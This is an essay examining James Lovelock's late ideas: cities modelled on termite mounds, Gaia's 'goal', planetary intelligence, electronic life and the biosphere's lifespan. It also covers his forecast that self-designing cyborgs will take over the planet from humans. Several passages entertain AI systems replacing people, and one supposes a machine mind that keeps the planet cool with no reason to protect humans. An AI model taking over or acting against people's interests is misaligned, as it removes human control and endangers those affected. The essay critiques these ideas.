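Lovelock's models for city living were Singapore and the termite mound. *Gaia visionary advocates city living to sit out the worst extremes* (Johnston, 2014) reports a talk at Oxford in which he praised Australian termites for building nests with air-conditioning towers. He said keeping Singapore cool was "remarkably inexpensive", even though it was 12 degrees hotter than the global average. He admitted that many people would have to give up the dream of a country house with a large garden, which uses much more energy than a city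 flat. A year later he told Newsweek about pictures of little plants growing between termite mounds, which he thought might be "a nice future for humans".

According to Pop Science Books' *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014), Lovelock compared Singapore's excess heat, given there as 12.5 degrees, with the 2 to 6 degrees of warming that people fear. But the two numbers measure different things. Singapore is hot because it lies near the equator, and it imports most of its food. Global warming would heat both Singapore and the farms that supply it. Schroeder (2015), in *Bleak Visions, Blind Spots*, similarly complains that Lovelock imagined cities as self-contained when they depend on flows of goods, people and information, and asks who would decide which people got a place. Lovelock did not expect there to be room for everyone and told Newsweek that he could contemplate a fall to about a billion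 people "with a great deal of equanimity".

Some biologists regard an ant's nest as a superorganism, one organism with many bodies, and Poole reports that Lovelock thought cities might be evolving into superorganisms too. He was still thinking along these lines at 101, when, according to Appleyard, he was considering hornets as a model for humanity, with an octopus-like life in water as the alternative.

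Godfrey-Smith's review contains a useful test of this idea, although he applies it to the Earth. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann rate a system as more like an organism when its parts cooperate a lot and conflict very little. A honeybee colony does well on both counts. Most workers leave breeding to the queen, so they have little to compete over. Human societies have a lot of both cooperation and conflict, and city dwellers have their own children and ambitions. A city is therefore a superorganism only to a limited degree.

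When the *Newsweek* interviewer asked how a society of human termites could produce a Shakespeare or an Einstein, Lovelock conceded the point but asked whether evolution "gives two hoots about any of that". It doesn't, but that also means evolution is no argument for living in nests, and people would have to choose to do so for their own reasons.

### A planet with a goal

Godfrey-Smith's main objection concerns Gaia itself. Unlike Dawkins, he doesn't rest his case on the lack of rival planets. He points out that a cow and its gut bacteria reproduce separately, yet together they have a fair claim to be an organism. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of acacia trees and the ants that live in and defend them.

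He then asks what happens with thousands of species instead of two. The acacia's partnership with its ants arose from competition between trees. Animals ate the trees, and those that housed ants left more offspring than those that didn't. On his account, the living world contains many such groups of cooperating species, which compete with one another across the Earth. If a new chemical helped the species that made it but would poison everything else once it became common, natural selection would still spread it. We can infer from life's survival so far that nothing sufficiently poisonous has arisen, but not that anything prevented it.

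This matters for Lovelock's plan to leave the countryside to Gaia. An animal that has evolved one way of coping with heat has probably evolved others, because selection has worked on the whole animal. We don't have the same reason to expect a second helpful feedback on the Earth after finding one. The Earth's past isn't reassuring either. Godfrey-Smith notes that the seas have largely frozen over at least once, and that oxygen probably rose to between 27 and 35 per cent of the air before falling to about 15 per cent.

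Lovelock replied that his critics read too much into the word "goal". In a passage that Friends of Darwin quotes, he distinguishes it from "purpose", which usually implies conscious action. He uses "goal" to mean the stable state that a system reaches and tends to keep. In this sense, a spinning top's goal is to spin on its axis, and Gaia's is to keep the Earth habitable.

The distinction answers the charge of mysticism, but it makes the goal too weak to be of much use. In this sense, a marble in a bowl has the goal of lying at the bottom, and the atmosphere of lifeless Mars has the goal of chemical equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith proposes a sense of "goal" between this one and conscious purpose: a system has a goal if design or selection has shaped it to produce that result. A body's temperature control has such a goal, but he denies that the Earth does.

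Some researchers are less sure, and recent work has proposed ways in which evolution might favour feedbacks that stabilise a whole planet. An animal's brain serves a body that selection has given goals, such as staying warm and finding food. If Godfrey-Smith is right, though, the Earth has no goals for humanity to serve in this way. People can still decide to use their knowledge to keep the planet habitable, but they would then be supplying the goal as well as the intelligence, which is a larger responsibility than Lovelock's metaphor suggests.

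### Planetary intelligence

The astrobiologists Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) later developed a version of Lovelock's second idea that avoids calling the Earth an organism. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, they define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on the scale of a planet and is part of how the planet's linked systems work. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that they call it a "thought experiment".

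They list five properties that such a planet should have:

- Its intelligence emerges from the whole and does not reside in any one part.
- Information flows through its networks.
- That information has meaning for the system, as a sugar gradient has for a bacterium.
- Its parts adapt to one another without needing a central authority.
- It maintains itself, by continually producing the conditions it needs to go on. They call this property autopoiesis.

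On this scale, today's Earth does worse than it did before people arrived. Frank and colleagues call it an "immature technosphere", a planet whose technology is powerful enough to change the climate but does so by accident. It has global networks full of meaningful information, but it is damaging the conditions they depend on. Lovelock thought the Earth had already become sentient through humans, at least in a rudimentary way, while Frank and colleagues think the harder part is still to come.

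In the model, a ratio, γ, measures the danger. It is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide multiplied by each person's emissions and by the largest population the planet can carry, divided by the natural birth rate and by the temperature change that civilisation can tolerate. When γ is greater than 1, the model's civilisation pushes the climate beyond that limit within a few generations, and its population falls steeply. In one run, starting from the conditions of 1850, the population halves within three centuries of the start of the Anthropocene. But the model's Anthropocene doesn't begin until about 2800, so the model illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict dates.

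The proposal by Frank and colleagues answers only part of Godfrey-Smith's objection. In a mature technosphere, people would regulate the planet on purpose, so the goal would come from them. But Frank and colleagues also suggest that the biosphere may have had its own intelligence before humans, since it treats a change in oxygen as a signal and responds. The objection still applies to this suggestion. A signal has to matter to someone, but more oxygen is good for some organisms and deadly for others, and their separate responses need not add up to what is good for the whole.

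The astrobiologists share Lovelock's interest in termites, and suggest that perhaps only species with an evolutionary history like that of ants or termites can cooperate on a global scale. But they would expect such a species to do more than cool its nests. Their examples of early planetary intelligence are the agreement to stop destroying the ozone layer and the search for dangerous asteroids, the threat Lovelock and Epton had chosen in 1975. Both apply knowledge to the planet as a whole. A civilisation that retreated into its cities and left everything outside to regulate itself would not meet their definition, however intelligent its inhabitants were.

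## Electronic life and the changes of mind before Novacene

Air-conditioned cities might shelter people from a few degrees of warming, but the brightening Sun will eventually make the Earth far hotter. In *A Rough Ride to the Future*, Lovelock imagined that life on this hotter Earth could be electronic, made of semiconductors instead of the carbon compounds that make up every known organism.

The Earthbound Report quotes Lovelock's sketch of "an electronic ecosystem". Silicon leaves would turn sunlight into electricity and store it. Electronic herbivores would live on the electricity and recycle the leaves. Without this recycling, the raw materials would end up locked in dead leaves. Lovelock also speculated about life made of diamond or of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which could withstand even more heat. Both materials are pure carbon, so he wanted to leave behind the wet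 chemistry of cells rather than carbon itself.

A solar panel captures more of the energy in sunlight than a leaf does. But a leaf grows from air, water and a few minerals, while making a panel takes mines, furnaces and a factory. Electronic life would have to do that manufacturing itself. Lovelock thought it might arise either by merging with people or by replacing them.

### Merging or making way

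His model for merging was endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another until the two become one. Godfrey-Smith describes the classic case, which Lynn Margulis argued for in the 1960s, before she worked on Gaia. A cell swallowed a bacterium that survived inside it, and the bacterium's descendants became the mitochondria that power our cells. The ancestors of plants later swallowed another bacterium, whose descendants now carry out photosynthesis.

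Lovelock told Newsweek in 2015 that his pacemaker made him "already endosymbiotic." It ran on a ten-year lithium battery, but he expected the next generation to draw power from the body. He also expected the internet to be "fully embedded in our bodies" fairly soon, and was already worried about being hacked.

A pacemaker that drew its energy from its host would be more like a mitochondrion. But mitochondria multiply inside the cell and pass from mother to child, whereas a surgeon has to fit each pacemaker. Until devices reproduce along with their owners, natural selection can't shape the pair as one organism. The worry about hacking also doesn't apply to mitochondria, because nobody outside the cell can send them new instructions.

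Poole reports that in 2014 Lovelock was breezy about computers replacing people. If people didn't merge with intelligent computers, he thought, the computers would be such a marvellous next stage of evolution that people should be happy to have brought them about. A year later he described a darker version to Newsweek, in which computers became self-sufficient and could "destroy us, our carbon life forms, and inherit the Earth". He thought this unlikely because computers were entirely rational, whereas creating and inventing took intuition, and he said "you can't do rational intuition".

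The two reassurances don't fit together well. If computers can't invent, it is hard to see how they could be a marvellous next stage by themselves. Merging humans with computers would solve the problem, because people would supply the intuition. Newsweek describes such a hybrid as the future Lovelock preferred.

### The argument from heat

Lovelock wanted electronic life because the Sun would eventually make the Earth too hot for carbon-based life. He told Newsweek that such life could not last beyond 100 million years, and that a more heat-resistant kind might extend life on Earth by another 500 million or even a billion years.

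The figure of 100 million years comes from a 1982 paper in *Nature*, *Life span of the biosphere*, by Lovelock and Whitfield. They reasoned that the Earth had stayed cool under a brightening Sun partly by losing carbon dioxide, and that little of the gas was left to lose. Caldeira and Kasting explain in *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992) that the 1982 model ended when carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million, the level then thought critical for most plants. The plants in the model therefore starved, and heat would have become a problem later, once the planet had no more carbon dioxide to lose.

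Caldeira and Kasting noticed that some plants need much less carbon dioxide. Maize, sugar cane and many grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates the gas inside the leaf and lets them survive on less than 10 parts per million. With these plants and a better climate model, the estimate rose to between 0.9 and 1.5 billion years, depending on whether carbon dioxide starvation or heat came first. Twenty-three years after this correction, Lovelock gave Newsweek his estimate of 100 million years.

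In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), Graham, Halevy and Abbot moved the date later again. Their argument depends on how strongly the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, responds to temperature. In the standard equation, a warming of ΔT multiplies the rate of weathering by e^(ΔT/Tₑ), where Tₑ is a constant that researchers estimate from data. Many earlier studies used a Tₑ of 13.7 degrees, so ten degrees of warming roughly doubled the rate. Recent evidence supports a value of 30 to 40 degrees. At 35, the same warming speeds up weathering by only a third.

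Weaker weathering leaves more carbon dioxide in the air for plants. Lovelock had proposed a feedback with Whitfield and Watson in which struggling organisms weather less rock. Here, that feedback then slows the decline in carbon dioxide, reverses it for a time, and helps carbon life last far longer than Lovelock expected.

In this model, heat kills land plants after 1.6 billion years if their limit is 50°C and after 1.86 billion if it is 65°C. The higher limit comes from a grass that grows near hot springs and can survive weeks of daily exposure to 65°C at its roots. The grass can do this only when a fungus carrying a particular virus lives inside it, so carbon life, too, can gain heat tolerance from a partner.

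Graham and colleagues' result depends on weathering responding weakly. Across all the values they tried, plants lasted from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) checked both extremes with a three-dimensional climate model. If weathering is strong enough to hold the temperature steady, plants starve after 1.35 billion years, or after 1.84 billion if some can live on one part per million of carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide stays constant instead, heat kills the last land plants after 1.87 billion years.

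Lovelock's sum no longer works with these dates. His 100 million years plus a further billion would end electronic life 1.1 billion years from now, when plants would still be growing on the newer estimates. He could reply that electronic life would start its extra time later. But Haqq-Misra and Wolf's latest dates fall at about the time the Earth loses its oceans, and Caldeira and Kasting expected it to then become like Venus, where the surface is at about 460°C. Ordinary silicon chips fail well below that temperature, so electronic life would need to be the diamond kind to last another billion years there.

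These spans don't indicate when intelligent machines will appear. The Sun will brighten by about 10 per cent over the next billion years, or about one part in a hundred million per century. If machines succeed people this century, it will be because of what people have built, not because the Sun is ageing.

The Earthbound Report criticises the 2014 book for confusing the two timescales. The book says at one point that readers can "relax" about climate change, since a hotter world suits electronic life, and at another that they should be concerned. A rise of three degrees by 2100 would make little difference to silicon-based life, but it could greatly harm the people who are supposed to build it.

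### "You can't do rational intuition"

Lovelock's claim that computers can't invent soon became harder to defend. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players often say they choose moves by feel. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's neural network to judge which moves looked promising, first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero (2017), started with only the rules and learned the rest by playing itself.

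Each step of arithmetic in such a program follows a rule, as Lovelock said. But nobody wrote down the rules by which AlphaZero rates one position above another, and it can't produce a chain of reasons for the rating. Judging without explicit rules or reasons is much of what people mean by intuition. In *Novacene* Lovelock accepted the two programs as evidence that machines could have intuition. Adrian Skelton, reviewing the book, suggests that the new age might be dated from AlphaZero.

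A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at Go doesn't settle whether a machine can invent. Mathematics is a harder test. In November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. Each way of choosing n entries, with one from each row and column, gives a product when the entries are multiplied together. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

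The minus signs make many terms cancel, so a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem is that the permanent can't be computed this quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), this eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs come with versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

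Both proofs compress the problem in a way Aaronson describes as highly nontrivial, and neither uses the large research programme that mathematicians had built to attack the question. Someone defending Lovelock could point out that both then end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But Newcomen's engine also combined parts that others had already used, and Lovelock never doubted that it was an invention.

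People did choose the problem, but Newcomen's problem also came from outside him, from flooded mines. Aaronson reports another result from the same day, a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The three computer scientists who published it wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had then checked and simplified them.

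So either machines have intuition or invention doesn't require it. Lovelock's 2015 reason for not fearing replacement fails in both cases. He had abandoned it himself by 2019, so he needed a different one.

### From taking over to keeping cool

Meanwhile, he had become much surer that replacement was coming. The *Guardian* interview of September 2016, in which he dismissed long-range forecasts, ran under the headline "Before the end of this century, robots will have taken over". James Renwick, one of the climate scientists who assessed the interview for Science Feedback, found "some interesting ideas" in it but thought it largely fanciful.

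Lovelock repeated his prediction about machines on BBC radio in August 2018, as Griffin (2018) reported in *Environmental expert James Lovelock says humans may have had their day*. He said that humans had perhaps "had our time". The AI of the day was "trivial", but he thought that forms of life based on it would before long "take over and run the planet for heaven knows how long". He had always said that people should avoid running the planet themselves and probably couldn't do it.

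In *Novacene*, a year later, he called these beings cyborgs. His cyborgs are entirely electronic, although the word usually means a creature that is part human and part machine, like Lovelock with his pacemaker. Slashdot's *100-Year-Old James Lovelock Predicts Humans Will Be Replaced by Self-Aware AI* quotes him as saying that they "will have designed and built themselves". He now saw humans as the ancestor of the new organism, having earlier seen them as a partner in it.

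He still told *Science Focus* that cyborgs would arise, "like us, from Darwinian evolution". That term applies only loosely to beings that design their own successors, and his older idea of accelerated evolution describes them better. People had been choosing which machines to keep and copy since 1712, and cyborgs would start to make these choices themselves.

Lovelock's biggest change of mind concerned heat. In 2014 electronic life appealed to him because it could live on an Earth too hot for carbon life. In *Novacene*, according to Bio Based Press, cyborgs too can survive only in a cool climate. Resurgence explains that they would therefore need organic life, which keeps the planet cool. This gave Lovelock a new reason not to fear them. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022), he wrote that there would be no war between humans and machines "because we need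 each other", and that "Gaia will keep the peace".

*Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere* (Lenton and von Bloh, 2001) supports the claim that life cools the Earth by speeding up the weathering of rock. But plants and soil microbes do this, while people have lately warmed the planet by clearing forests and burning coal. A cyborg that wanted a cool planet would therefore have a reason to protect the rainforest, but this reason would not extend to protecting people.

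Appleyard describes the cyborgs as thinking thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind might find another way to cool the planet, such as a sunshade in space, so even the forests might not be safe for long. The sunshade would need endless upkeep, but it isn't obvious that a cyborg would mind.

The new argument also undercuts the old one. If Lovelock's cyborgs depend on living things to keep them cool, they can't outlast those living things by a billion years unless they learn to do the cooling themselves, and then they no longer need us. Machines that keep the peace because they depend on carbon-based life can't, at the same time, be machines that carry life on after it has died.

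### Is AI already alive?

Lovelock thought in 2018 that new forms of life were still to come. The biologist William Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, argues that they are already taking shape in data centres. He defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment, and thinks AI systems have all four. He answers the objection that these systems depend on hardware and electricity that people provide by saying that every living thing depends on its surroundings. His examples are a virus, which does nothing until it enters a cell, and humans, who would die without an atmosphere.

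This is a good reply to that objection, since wheat depends on farmers and nobody doubts that it is alive. But the definition lets in too much. Pop songs and car models also exist in many copies, vary, and survive or disappear depending on what people like, and making the copies takes energy. A virus at least directs the cell to copy it, and a grain of wheat builds the plant. By contrast, it is mostly engineers and their software that control when an AI model is copied, and mostly people who make the chips it runs on.

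Lovelock's electronic ecosystem sets a stricter standard, since its leaves gather their own energy and its herbivores recycle its materials. Today's data centres need people for both. That might change as robots take over more of the work of mines and factories, and Haseltine's case would then be much stronger.

It would still not show that the new life was aware of anything. Haseltine says that life requires neither a nervous system nor pain, so by his definition a system could be alive, as influenza is, without being aware. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a machine might prove theorems and design its successors without being conscious. This matters a great deal because Lovelock asks people to be glad about the succession.

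### The John the Baptist species

The Earthbound Report's reviewer finds "something of a dark side" in the 2014 book, writing that what matters to Lovelock is that life endures, with or without humanity. On this reading, people need only survive long enough to build sentient computers, and a few million people in cooled cities would be enough. The reviewer asks what happens to everyone else and says that Lovelock doesn't answer.

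Poole is gentler and thinks it unfair to call this way of thinking misanthropic. But he finds in it a detached, "goddess's-eye view" of humanity, in which people are interesting in the way ants are and, at best, prepare the way for something greater, as "the John the Baptist species for the glorious robot future".

Lovelock had several answers. When Prospect asked him whether humanity was doomed, he said that anyone who believes in Darwin must think "all species are doomed", because they have to evolve and change. He added that we like to think the change will be for the better, "but who can be sure of this?" The reply is honest, but it doesn't meet the objection, because every person is doomed too and we still think it matters when and how they die.

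He also thought that something valuable would survive. In *Novacene*, as Resurgence quotes it, humanity is about to pass on "the gift of knowing" to new intelligent beings. This reflected his changing view of the universe. He told Newsweek in 2015 that he was coming round to the idea, from the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, that the universe was set up so that intelligent life was bound to appear somewhere. By 2019, according to Bio Based Press, he was writing that the universe might exist in order to produce and sustain intelligence. He had spent decades denying that Gaia had any conscious purpose, so this was a large concession. Even if the universe were made for intelligence, it wouldn't obviously follow that intelligent machines must displace intelligent people.

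Most people value their own lives and their children's for more than the knowledge they contain, so handing that knowledge on would not be enough for them. They might still be glad to think that something they had made would be there to look at the stars when the Earth becomes too hot for anyone like them. Lovelock's argument from heat describes that succession, which is more than a billion years away. But the succession he predicted in 2016 and 2018 would come within the lifetime of people already born, who could reasonably want a say in it.
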